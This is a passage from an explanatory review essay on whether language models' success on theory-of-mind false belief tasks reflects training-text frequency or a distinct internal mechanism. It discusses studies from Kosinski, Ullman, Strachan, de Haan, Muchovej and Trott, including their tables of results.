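# Theory of mind in language models: training-text frequency or a distinct internal mechanism?

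## The false belief task and three explanations of success

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict behaviour from them. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. People use this ability to work out what a speaker is referring to, interpret non-literal remarks and cooperate on tasks (*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, 2025). Large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, now correctly answer many of the questions psychologists devised to test for theory of mind in children. Researchers disagree about what produces those correct answers.

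The standard test of theory of mind is the false belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* An experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is where she put it. Her belief has to be false because, if it matched the facts, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes.

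The true belief condition is the same except that Sally watches Anne move the marble, so she will look for it in the box. A tester needs both versions because a child or program that always named the first hiding place would pass every false belief story without considering what Sally saw, but would fail the true belief version.

Baron-Cohen and his co-authors guarded against shortcuts with two control questions instead of a true belief version, one about where the marble really was and one about where it had been in the beginning. All 61 children answered both correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed on both trials. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did, although their group had a higher average mental age. The 16 who failed all pointed to where the marble really was, even on the second trial, when it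 was in the experimenter's pocket. Neither random pointing nor a preference for one spot therefore explains their errors. Saxe (2008) describes in *1985 paper on the theory of mind* how most three-year-olds make the same mistake and most five-year-olds do not.

### The false photograph task

A child can answer the question about Sally wrongly for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. Saxe gives the example of impulse control, since the child has to resist pointing to where the object really is. The child may also have trouble keeping an outdated state of affairs in mind alongside the present one, whether or not the outdated version is someone's belief.

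Debbie Zaitchik devised a control for this in 1990, the false photograph task. In a version adapted to Sally's story, Sally puts her ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid photograph of it. Anne then moves the ball to the box. Before showing the child the picture, the experimenter asks where the ball will be in it. The right answer is again the basket.

The photograph task is a natural control because it shares much of its structure with the false belief task. In both stories an object moves, and the child has to report its old location while knowing the new one. The old location is preserved in a photograph in one story and in a person's belief in the other. A child who fails both tasks probably has a general difficulty with outdated information. A child who passes the photograph task but fails the belief task has a difficulty more specific to minds. Two separate papers reported this second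 pattern in autistic children soon after Zaitchik's task appeared.

The false photograph task is not a perfect match for the false belief task, though. A photograph of the ball in the basket accurately shows where the ball was when Sally took the picture, whereas her belief is about where the ball is now, and it is wrong. A signpost that someone has turned round would be a closer counterpart, because it too misrepresents the present. The name "false photograph" hides the difference between an outdated photograph and a false belief. That difference leaves some room to argue that the two tasks differ in more than the presence of a mind.

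### What brain imaging found with this contrast

The idea that reasoning about minds might have its own machinery draws heavily on experiments that compared these two kinds of story. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) had adults read short stories during functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Earlier imaging studies had found that the temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain, was active during stories about both false and true beliefs, and researchers had concluded that it was not specific to theory of mind. Saxe and Kanwisher replied that this does not follow, because a region for reasoning about beliefs should respond to true beliefs as well as false ones. They argued that belief stories should instead be compared with stories that have the same logic but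 don't involve a mind.

In one of their belief stories, John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche and she believes him. In one of the photograph stories, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film develops. Parts of the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain responded more to the belief stories. For seven people who took part in two experiments, Saxe and Kanwisher located the region with one set of stories and measured it with the other. Its signal rose by 1.6 per cent over rest for false beliefs and by 0.7 per cent for false photographs. Readers were slightly slower on the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so the belief stories were not simply harder. The region was also not reacting to people as such, since descriptions of a person's height or clothing raised its activity no more than descriptions of objects did.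 Stories about what someone wanted raised it more.

This is good evidence for a strong preference, but weaker evidence that the region does nothing else, since 0.7 per cent is not zero. Saxe and Kanwisher noted that attention tasks also change activity in the same area, and left open whether the same tissue is responsible. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell rejected outright the claim that the right side is selective.

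Another set of human findings, on the brain's language network, is perhaps more relevant to systems that learn from text. This network is a group of mostly left-sided areas that respond to words and sentences. *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network* (Shain, Paunov and colleagues, 2023), a study of 151 people, reports no evidence that it takes part in reasoning about beliefs, though one might expect it to, since much of what people know about each other comes through talk. All the core language areas responded more to false belief stories than to false photograph stories, but the effect shrank by 84 per cent once the researchers controlled for linguistic differences between the stories, such as how predictable each word was and how far apart grammatically linked words stood. In a film without words, scenes that invite thoughts about a character's mind produced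 no such effect in the language areas. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, an experiment with 43 people, examined the theory-of-mind network instead. That network tracked mental-state content in both spoken stories and silent films, but tracked an expository text only weakly.

In adult humans, language and reasoning about minds seem to rely on largely separate brain tissue. Language models may not be divided this way, because their design does not require it. But studies of these models need the same methodological caution, because belief stories and photograph stories use somewhat different language. Shain's result shows that this difference alone can make an area that processes wording look like one that processes beliefs.

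### The parts of a language model and how to score its answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. The list at a given layer and token position is called the activation there, and researchers often call each place in a layer's list a unit. A model with 30 layers and lists of 4,000 numbers has 120,000 units, and an experimenter can record or alter any of them.

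Most of the revising happens within a position, but attention heads move information between positions. When the input ends with "Sally will look for the marble in the", the last token is "the", which by itself gives no information about baskets or boxes. Attention heads can bring in information from the earlier positions where the story mentioned the basket, the box and Sally's departure. The model uses the activation at the final layer and last position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

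A base model has only learned to predict text in this way. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions or to write out reasoning before it answers, which produces a post-trained model. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 openly available models on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about what speakers imply, and found that the post-trained versions were more accurate than the base versions. Base models therefore give clearer evidence of what ordinary text can teach, because a post-trained model's success may come partly from the later training.

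Experimenters can score an answer without asking the model to write anything. They give it the story and the start of a sentence, and read off the probabilities of the two candidate words. Suppose that after the true belief story the model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over all other words. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.30 / 0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

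The model favours "box" with log odds of 1.10, which is correct because Sally saw the move. Zero would mean no preference, and a negative number would mean a preference for "basket". Suppose that after the false belief story "box" gets 0.12 and "basket" gets 0.24. The log odds are then ln(0.12 / 0.24), or about −0.69, so the model favours "basket", which is also correct. The difference between the two log odds, about 1.79, measures how much the answer shifted because Sally saw the move. If the log odds had been 1.10 after both stories, the model would have passed the true belief version and failed the false belief version, and the difference of zero would show that its answer didn't depend on what Sally saw.

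Log odds measure how strongly a model favors one answer over another, which a count of right and wrong answers does not. But they depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same log odds, 1.10, as 0.6 and 0.2, although in the first case the model gave almost all of its probability to other words. When the candidate answers are several tokens long, a longer answer also tends to get a lower total probability because of its length. Tsvilodub and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the log probabilities of each answer's tokens.

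### Three explanations

Suppose, then, that a model passes both versions of Sally's story, and many others like it. There are three main accounts of why.

According to the frequency explanation, success reflects how often mental-state text and similar stories occur in the training data. Mental-state text describes what people think, know, want or feel, and is common in novels, news reports and forum posts. The Sally and Anne story has been in print since 1985, often with the answer. A model that has learned which words tend to follow which could produce "basket" with no internal record of what Sally believes. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) asked whether the statistical patterns of language are enough to explain theory of mind in humans as well. If frequency is the whole explanation, accuracy should fall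 as a story's wording and setting become less common in text, even when the logic of who saw what stays the same. Accuracy should fall much less if the model uses a mechanism that tracks who saw what, whether or not that mechanism is specific to mental states.

The distinct-mechanism explanation is that models succeed by using internal components or representations specific to minds. It is the counterpart, for models, of the claim about the temporo-parietal junction. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to make "specific" precise for human thinking. It treats a theory of mind as a small programming language whose basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". The language does not include the fact that people cannot walk through walls, even though anyone predicting a person's route through a maze has to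 use that fact. A distinct mechanism in a language model would be similar in outline. It would handle "Sally thinks that" whatever came after "that", and would draw on the rest of the model for facts about marbles and boxes. Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that if an experimenter disables the right components, the model should stop answering correctly about false beliefs but still answer correctly about false photographs.

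The general-mechanism explanation also holds that the model computes something, but with components that serve non-social tasks as well, such as tracking objects or outdated records. Such components would process Sally's belief and the Polaroid in the same way, as records of an old location. Economy is one reason to favour this explanation. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that pressure to compress may favour reusing one mechanism across related social tasks, and the same reasoning seems to extend to beliefs and photographs. If the explanation is right, removing components that the model needs to answer correctly about Sally should damage its answers about the Polaroid to about the same degree, and a model that is poor at one task should be poor at the other.

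In practice, these predictions may not separate the explanations cleanly. Stories about beliefs and stories about photographs use different vocabulary, so a model that relies only on stored word patterns might store the two sets in different places. Disabling one set would then leave the other intact, which would look like evidence of a distinct mechanism for reasoning about minds. The comparison supports the distinct-mechanism explanation only if the experimenter has matched the wording closely, as the 84 per cent result shows. A model could also fall between the explanations, using general machinery to track the old location and a small dedicated component to link that location to Sally.

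The frequency explanation may also be compatible with the other two, because frequent text may produce a mechanism. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and in many stories the next word depends on what a character has failed to notice. If a model is trained on enough of these stories, a component that keeps track of who saw what may lower its error with less capacity than a separate pattern for every plot would need. Success would then rise with the amount of mental-state text in training and also rest on a mechanism, distinct or general. Similarly, children who take part in more family conversation tend to do better on theory-of-mind tasks, and few people infer that they are only repeating phrases. A link between the amount of such text and success therefore does not by itself exclude either mechanism. The frequency explanation excludes them only in a stronger form, which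 holds that the model reproduces patterns of wording and computes nothing further about who believes what.

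## Models that pass standard tests and fail altered ones

The debate over false beliefs in language models grew quickly after Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested eleven models on 40 stories that should not have appeared in their training data. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data stopped before September of that year. Writing new stories was a sensible precaution because Sally and Anne appear so often in print, and it was simpler than searching training data for leaked test items.

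Twenty of the stories follow the pattern of Sally and Anne. In the other twenty, a character finds a container with the wrong label, a design that Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced in 1987. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete a sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and the right word is "popcorn". In a separate run, it completes a sentence in which she calls a friend about the bag she has just found, and the right word is "chocolate". GPT-4 gave the right word in all 1,000 samples for both sentences.

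Each story came with three true-belief controls. In the controls for Sam's story, she looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions, making eight versions with two questions each. A model got credit for a story only if it answered all 16 questions correctly. Choosing between the two words at random would succeed about once in 65,536 attempts (2^16). Always repeating the label would also fail, because that answer is wrong in the version where Sam looks inside first.

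Small and older models solved no stories. The January 2022 version of the largest GPT-3 model solved 5 per cent, and the November 2022 version solved 20 per cent, as did ChatGPT-3.5. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent (90 per cent of the stories about labels and 60 per cent of those about moved objects). The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), has the same totals. Kosinski puts GPT-4 level with six-year-old children, using a meta-analysis of 178 studies. Those studies generally scored children less strictly, so the comparison, if anything, understates GPT-4's relative performance.

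The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 90 per cent of the stories in an early form of the test, 60 per cent after Kosinski revised the wording, and 20 per cent once he added the true belief versions as controls. So for 40 per cent of the stories, it had passed the false belief version but failed at least one control. The same changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95 to 75 per cent.

Kosinski also reports that scores on the two kinds of story have a correlation of 0.98 across models, and takes this to suggest a single underlying ability. This seems like weak evidence, because the models differ enormously in size and any two skills that improve with size would correlate across them.

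### Small changes that should reverse the answer

The first version of Kosinski's paper had no true belief controls, and on that test GPT-3.5 performed about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered each in four ways that made the original answer wrong. One was the story of Sam's bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while he is away. In the original stories, GPT-3.5 had given a probability of 99 per cent to "chocolate" as Sam's belief and 98 per cent to "basket" as John's.

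| Change to the story | Probability of "popcorn" or "box" | Probability of "chocolate" or the cat's first place |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 0% | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 0% | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is inside | 2% | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 10% | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 0% | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, and John looks around | 0% | 97% |
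| Mark calls John to tell him he will move the cat | 0% | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 1% | 99% |

GPT-3.5 kept to the original answer in all eight cases. Its clearest failure is perhaps on the question about Mark, who put the cat in the box himself. Ullman offers the stronger form of the frequency explanation, suggesting that the model may have picked up a pattern from repeated exposure to stories like Sally and Anne, in which people look for a thing where it isn't.

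The changes did have some effect. The early test also asked what Sam, who is delighted to have found the bag, "loves eating". For the ordinary bag, GPT-3.5 gave popcorn a probability of 14 per cent and chocolate 82 per cent. For the transparent bag, it gave popcorn 58 per cent and chocolate 36 per cent. This was a shift in the right direction, though the answer to the direct question about her belief hardly moved. Ullman had at first reported an error on this second question as well, but he traced it to a double space in his prompt, which was enough to make "chocolate" the likelier word again. A stray space should not have changed the answer if the model had kept a stable record of what Sam believes.

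Some of the altered stories have flaws. The one in which Mark calls ahead still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which seems inconsistent with the call. The one that focuses on Mark ends by saying that neither man knows what happened in his absence, which a reader could take as a hint that the cat has moved again.

Kosinski objected that eight variants of two stories cannot show how often a model fails, and that no number of failures proves an ability to be missing. Ullman had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that if a machine gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and credit it with 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the answers. Ullman seems right if the claim is that a model has a general procedure. Kosinski comes close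 to conceding the point in his revised scoring, under which a model fails a whole story if it makes one error in 16. One of his added controls, in which a cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, is nearly the same as Ullman's variant with a trusted friend. GPT-4 passed this control in the popcorn story, with 99.6 per cent on "popcorn".

### Why the transparent container is hard

GPT-4 still failed some of the altered tests that GPT-3.5 had failed. Shapira and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, cite their finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 per cent of the time when the container was transparent.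 Guessing between the contents and the label would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so both models clearly favoured the label.

One possible reason for these failures is that the models had memorized a story in which a wrong label fools somebody, and followed it regardless of the details. Another is that they track beliefs well enough but don't understand transparency well. Kosinski compares this with an intelligence test that underprivileged children failed because they did not know what a regatta was.

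Pi and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were missing by adding one step at a time to 14 stories and running each version 20 times on each model. In the unmodified versions, where a woman reads the label on a transparent container, both models scored about 20 per cent. Calling the container "see-through", or adding that anyone can see inside it, made no difference. Adding that she looks at the container raised GPT-4's score to 40 per cent. Adding that she looks at it and recognises what is inside raised GPT-4's score to 90 per cent and GPT-3.5's to 54 per cent. Pi and colleagues then used two more versions to test whether any similar sentence would have the same effect. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent when the woman recognised what the label said, and 56 per cent when she visualised what was inside.

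So GPT-4 mainly had difficulty inferring that a character who looks at something recognises it. Pi and colleagues conclude that it does more than match surface patterns, because the helpful sentence did not make the stories any more similar to the ones it could already solve. That inference is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 tracks beliefs reliably. As Pi and colleagues point out, inferring what a person knows from what she sees is a large part of what a false belief task measures, and a sentence saying that she recognises the contents comes close to stating her belief. GPT-4 still had to find what the contents were and answer with them rather than the label. It made the inference from seeing to knowing in most of Kosinski's controls, where the character opens the container and looks in, but mostly failed when it had to work out from the word "transparent" that she could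 see the contents.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter answering Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers may have trained newer models directly on false belief tasks, which would explain the sudden jump in scores. A model trained this way should find false beliefs where there are none, and they propose the transparent container as a test. GPT-4's 20 per cent fits their prediction, but it would equally fit a model that had read many stories about misleading labels, so the test can't show that anybody deliberately trained it on false belief tasks. Pang and colleagues also ask for tasks that differ from the published ones in their whole pattern, not only in names and objects, and Kosinski's stories do not meet that requirement.

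### Adults on the same tests

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not trouble anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B (an open model from Meta) all scored close to the maximum on the standard false belief task, on both published and newly written stories. The GPT models did badly on altered stories like Ullman's, as expected, but the 757 people who took the same test also failed on half of the alterations.

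This result considerably weakens the argument from altered stories. If adults fail half of them, failure alone can't show that a theory of mind is missing. But the result doesn't show that the models have one, either. People might fail because the stories are confusing, or because people too follow a familiar script when they read quickly. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether their respondents had followed the script or overlooked a physical fact such as transparency.

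Strachan and colleagues' larger battery of tests, which drew on 1,907 people in all, includes a case where a wrong answer does not come from a wrong inference. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people on such questions, usually replying that the story left the matter unclear. Only two of 349 responses from the GPT models claimed that the speaker had known. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so it had evidently been able to work out the answer but did not commit to it. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than the human participants on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it had a general bias towards attributing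 ignorance.

Most of these stories concern one person's view of the world. Higher-order tasks nest one mental state inside another, as when Adu thinks that Lily thinks that Lin is cool. Street and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level. Success on these tasks also depends on the wording. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order version of the Sally and Anne test but did not always pass reworded versions.

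### Models trained to reason

Since 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their training rewards them for correct answers that a program can check. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested the reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude on Ullman's alterations, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. Because Ullman's stories are public, the researchers wrote a new story for each alteration. They scored every answer and its explanation from 0 to 1.

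These models handled most of the alterations with little trouble. Claude with reasoning got full marks on 10 of the 14 questions. Without reasoning, it averaged 0.70 on the same 10. In one question that it answered poorly without reasoning, a man puts toys in a shoe box, labels the box "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Claude answered that he would believe the label, then corrected itself when the experimenters asked why.

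No model fully solved the other two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest. While Adu is out, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and then Adu comes back. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. Claude answered "chest", and the summary of its reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene.

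The expected answer is open to doubt. Both stories end as Adu walks in, with the remark that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Neither mentions that he looks around, so it is reasonable to answer that he will go to the place where he left the flower. Ullman had found that GPT-3.5 still erred when John looked carefully around the room, but the new stories omit that detail. Claude's remark about a classic task does look as if it recognized a familiar plot, but written reasoning doesn't always show accurately what produced an answer, and one story per alteration is very little evidence.

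De Haan and colleagues also reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025, which point to a different weakness. The scores are for ParaphrasedToMi, a large set of reworded stories in the style of Sally and Anne. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100 per cent of the false belief questions correctly but only 36 per cent of the true belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, got 38.5 per cent of the false belief questions right and 80.5 per cent of the true belief ones. The scores of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, changed with its reasoning effort setting as follows.

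| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False belief questions | True belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini attributed false beliefs more often but was no better at telling when a character had one. Anyone who saw only its false belief scores would have concluded that reasoning had nearly solved the problem. By contrast, o1's true belief score rose from 37 to 49 per cent with more reasoning, while its false belief score stayed near 97. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may well have lost the bias towards attributing false beliefs.

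De Haan and colleagues believe that training a model to reason makes it more reliable at finding solutions its base model could already reach, but adds no new kind of reasoning about minds. Their comparison fits this view but cannot establish it because, as they acknowledge, Claude with its reasoning switched off is still a post-trained model, not a base model.

### Do a model's predictions and explanations fit together?

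A person with a theory of mind can reason from beliefs and desires to an action, and from an action back to the beliefs and desires behind it. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's answers in the two directions agree. In their stories, Jason stands beside a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either one, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

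GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort. The task is easy because the nearby box is the right prediction 85 per cent of the time, but always predicting that box matched GPT-4o's answers less well than the rule-based model did.

Muchovej and colleagues then moved every case to a film festival, where one film of unknown genre starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. The logic is the same, with waiting in place of walking. GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it had to infer beliefs from actions, the correlation was 0.78, and when it had to infer desires, it was 0.18. Part of the mismatch could come from GPT-4o misjudging how much people dislike waiting. Nearly all the tests above concern beliefs, which carried over between settings much better than desires did.

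Their last test compares GPT-4o only with itself, inside one setting. Bayes' rule links the two directions of reasoning:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges, and expects apples in the basket. GPT-4o predicts that he will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he believes the box contains only oranges, and 0.1 if he believes it contains apples. If the two beliefs are equally likely beforehand, then given that he crossed the room, the probability that he believed the box contained only oranges is

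(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If GPT-4o, asked directly, gave that belief a probability of 0.5, its inference would contradict its own predictions.

GPT-4o failed this test in both settings. It also fell short on an easier one, in which the researchers gave it back a belief or desire it had inferred and checked whether it would predict the action it had just explained. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's action predictions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states, and that it has no single causal model of how minds produce behaviour. The claim that they are unrelated seems too strong for the easier test, which required near-perfect agreement. Given how Strachan's adults performed, people might not meet that standard either. The tests date from November 2024 and cover only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

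The result is mainly evidence against a unified theory of mind, one that would work equally well for every question about a person. It is weaker evidence against a narrower component that tracks who believes what, and the distinct-mechanism explanation requires only that component to account for Sally's story.

### Matching answers and matching computations

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the disagreement comes from an unclear standard. One standard is whether a model gives the answers that people give, and another is whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Kosinski leans towards the first, and cites Turing's view that the difference between having an ability and behaving as if one had it is meaningless in practice. Muchovej and colleagues focus on the computation, although they would accept one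 quite unlike the human one if it was coherent. Researchers who accept all the results so far could therefore still disagree about whether GPT-4 has a theory of mind.

Answers alone can't settle the second question, because programs that work differently can give the same answers. One program that predicts where people will look for things might keep a list of what each character has seen. Another might store ten thousand plots with their endings and use the closest match. The two would agree on any story close enough to a stored plot. An unfamiliar story can expose the second program, but a tester can't know in advance how unfamiliar it must be. Larger matched tests, such as the 192 passages that researchers have since put to 41 open models, rule out more shortcuts but not all of them. Ullman adds that publishing a systematic list of alterations would let developers train the next model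 on it. That model could then pass every item by storing more cases.

Failures do not settle the question either. The program that keeps lists would get the transparent bag wrong if it counted Sam as having seen the popcorn only when the text contained a word such as "looked". It would still be tracking beliefs, but with a bad rule for what people can see. A third program might record the earlier location of every object, for photographs and people alike, and would make the same mistake with the cat in the transparent box. Each of the three explanations of success can therefore also explain the failures.

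Ullman rejects Kosinski's dilemma that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. People can ignore a recording at a door that wishes them a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words, because how they should interpret the words depends partly on what they know about the source. Similarly, a false belief task can be a good test for children but a poor one for language models, because children learn from far less text and there is independent reason to think their minds work differently.

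This reply is reasonable as long as there is independent evidence about how the model works. Without that evidence, a sceptic could dismiss even a high score on a well-controlled test. Researchers can get it by recording the model's activations while it reads about Sally, and by checking which answers change when they disable part of the model.

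## How far language statistics account for human answers: 41 open models

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model's answers with people's answers to the same stories, mainly to learn about people. Psychologists disagree about how much of the human ability to reason about beliefs is innate and how much comes from experience. On one view, children build part of it from language, for instance from verbs like "know" and "believe" and from the way conversations work. A language model learns only from text, so researchers can use it to test how much of this ability language alone could produce. If a model's predictions fully accounted for people's answers on a false belief task, exposure to language might be enough to explain those answers.

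### A set of 192 passages

The researchers wrote 12 new scenarios. In one, Sean is reading a book. He puts it in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket, and then Anna comes into the room. In the false belief version, Sean leaves to get something to eat, and then Anna moves the book to the basket. In the true belief version, Sean watches her move it and then leaves. In both versions, he comes back wanting to read more, and the last sentence stops just before naming a location.

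Each scenario has 16 versions because four features vary independently, each with two settings. There are 192 passages in total.

| Feature | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| What Sean saw | Anna moving the book | Nothing, because he was away |
| Last sentence | "Sean thinks the book is in the" | "Sean goes to get the book from the" |
| Location mentioned first | The box | The basket |
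| Location mentioned most recently | The box | The basket |

Every passage mentions each location twice, which is presumably why Sean needs a sweater.

This balancing blocks many shortcuts. Each passage is paired with one that differs only in whether Sean saw the move and so has the opposite right answer. A program that ignores what he saw will therefore score 50 per cent overall, even if it always names the location it read last or combines such a rule with the wording of the last sentence. The order of locations did affect GPT-3, the only model in the first study, which leaned towards the place where the character had put the object when the passage mentioned that place first.

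Balancing can't remove the words that tell a reader what Sean saw. In the passages about Sean, "watches" appears only in the true belief version and "while he is away" only in the false belief version. A program that linked each phrase to its answer would get every version of this story right without keeping any record of beliefs. The word "leaves" would not be enough, since Sean leaves in both. The passages therefore rule out shortcuts based on where and how often the locations appear, but not a stored pattern for the kind of plot that all 12 scenarios share.

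### The human score

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person read one passage and then, on a new page, typed the missing word. They also answered two questions about where the object was at the start and at the end. The researchers excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers and 17 who typed a word that named neither location. Of the remaining 613, 82.7 per cent typed the right word.

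The human accuracy of 82.7 per cent depends a good deal on the exclusions. If the researchers had dropped only the answers that named neither location, it would have been 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's 74.5 per cent. There is good reason to prefer the higher figure, because three quarters of the wrong answers to the two control questions named neither location, so many of these people had probably not read the story. But the higher figure covers only people who had shown that they followed the plot, while GPT-3 answered both control questions correctly for 86 per cent of the items. Some of GPT-3's shortfall may therefore come from losing track of the object rather than from misjudging what Sean believes.

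### Results for the open models

The GPT-3 model in the first study was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI never disclosed the model's size, and outsiders could not inspect its training data. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the same passages to 41 models that anyone can download. These models come from five families (Pythia, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5) and have between 14 million and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The passages are becoming a standard set, and Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) also used them to test 17 open models in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*.

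For each passage, the researchers computed the log odds each model gave to the place where the character had put the object, relative to the place where it ended up. A positive value means the model rated the first place as more likely, which is correct when the character has a false belief. The researchers tested whether each model's log odds depended on what the character had seen, after controlling for the wording and the order in which the places were mentioned. At the usual threshold, 41 tests would be expected to give about two false positives, so they used a stricter one.

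Fourteen of the 41 models (34 per cent) passed, all with a shift in the right direction. When all the models were analysed together, the log odds of the first place over the second were 1.5 lower on average if the character had seen the move, which made the odds in favour of the second place about 4.5 times as high (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). The other 27 models may still be slightly sensitive to what the character saw, because a test that generalises from 12 scenarios can easily miss a small effect.

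A model can be sensitive in this sense and still be wrong much of the time. Suppose its log odds for the first place are 2.0 in the false belief version and 0.5 in the true belief version. The difference of 1.5 is in the right direction, but the model favours the first place both times, so it gets the true belief version wrong. The researchers also ran seven models, most of them larger, separately on a hosted service. All seven were sensitive to what the character saw, but Mixtral 8x7B Instruct was only 57.8 per cent accurate, probably for this reason.

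| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing between the two locations | 50% |
| The 41 open models, on average | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, the best of the seven extra models | 73.4% |
| The best of the 41 open models | 74.5% |
| GPT-3 in the first study | 74.5% |
| The 613 people who passed the control questions | 82.7% |

The best results came from OLMo 2 13B, in both its base and post-trained versions. This removes one doubt about the first study. When the researchers scored the word each model produced, text-davinci-002 got 73.4 per cent right, while the original GPT-3 of about the same size got only 60.4 per cent. The extra accuracy could have come from OpenAI's later training of text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, but the base version of OLMo 2 13B had no such training.

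### Model size and amount of training text

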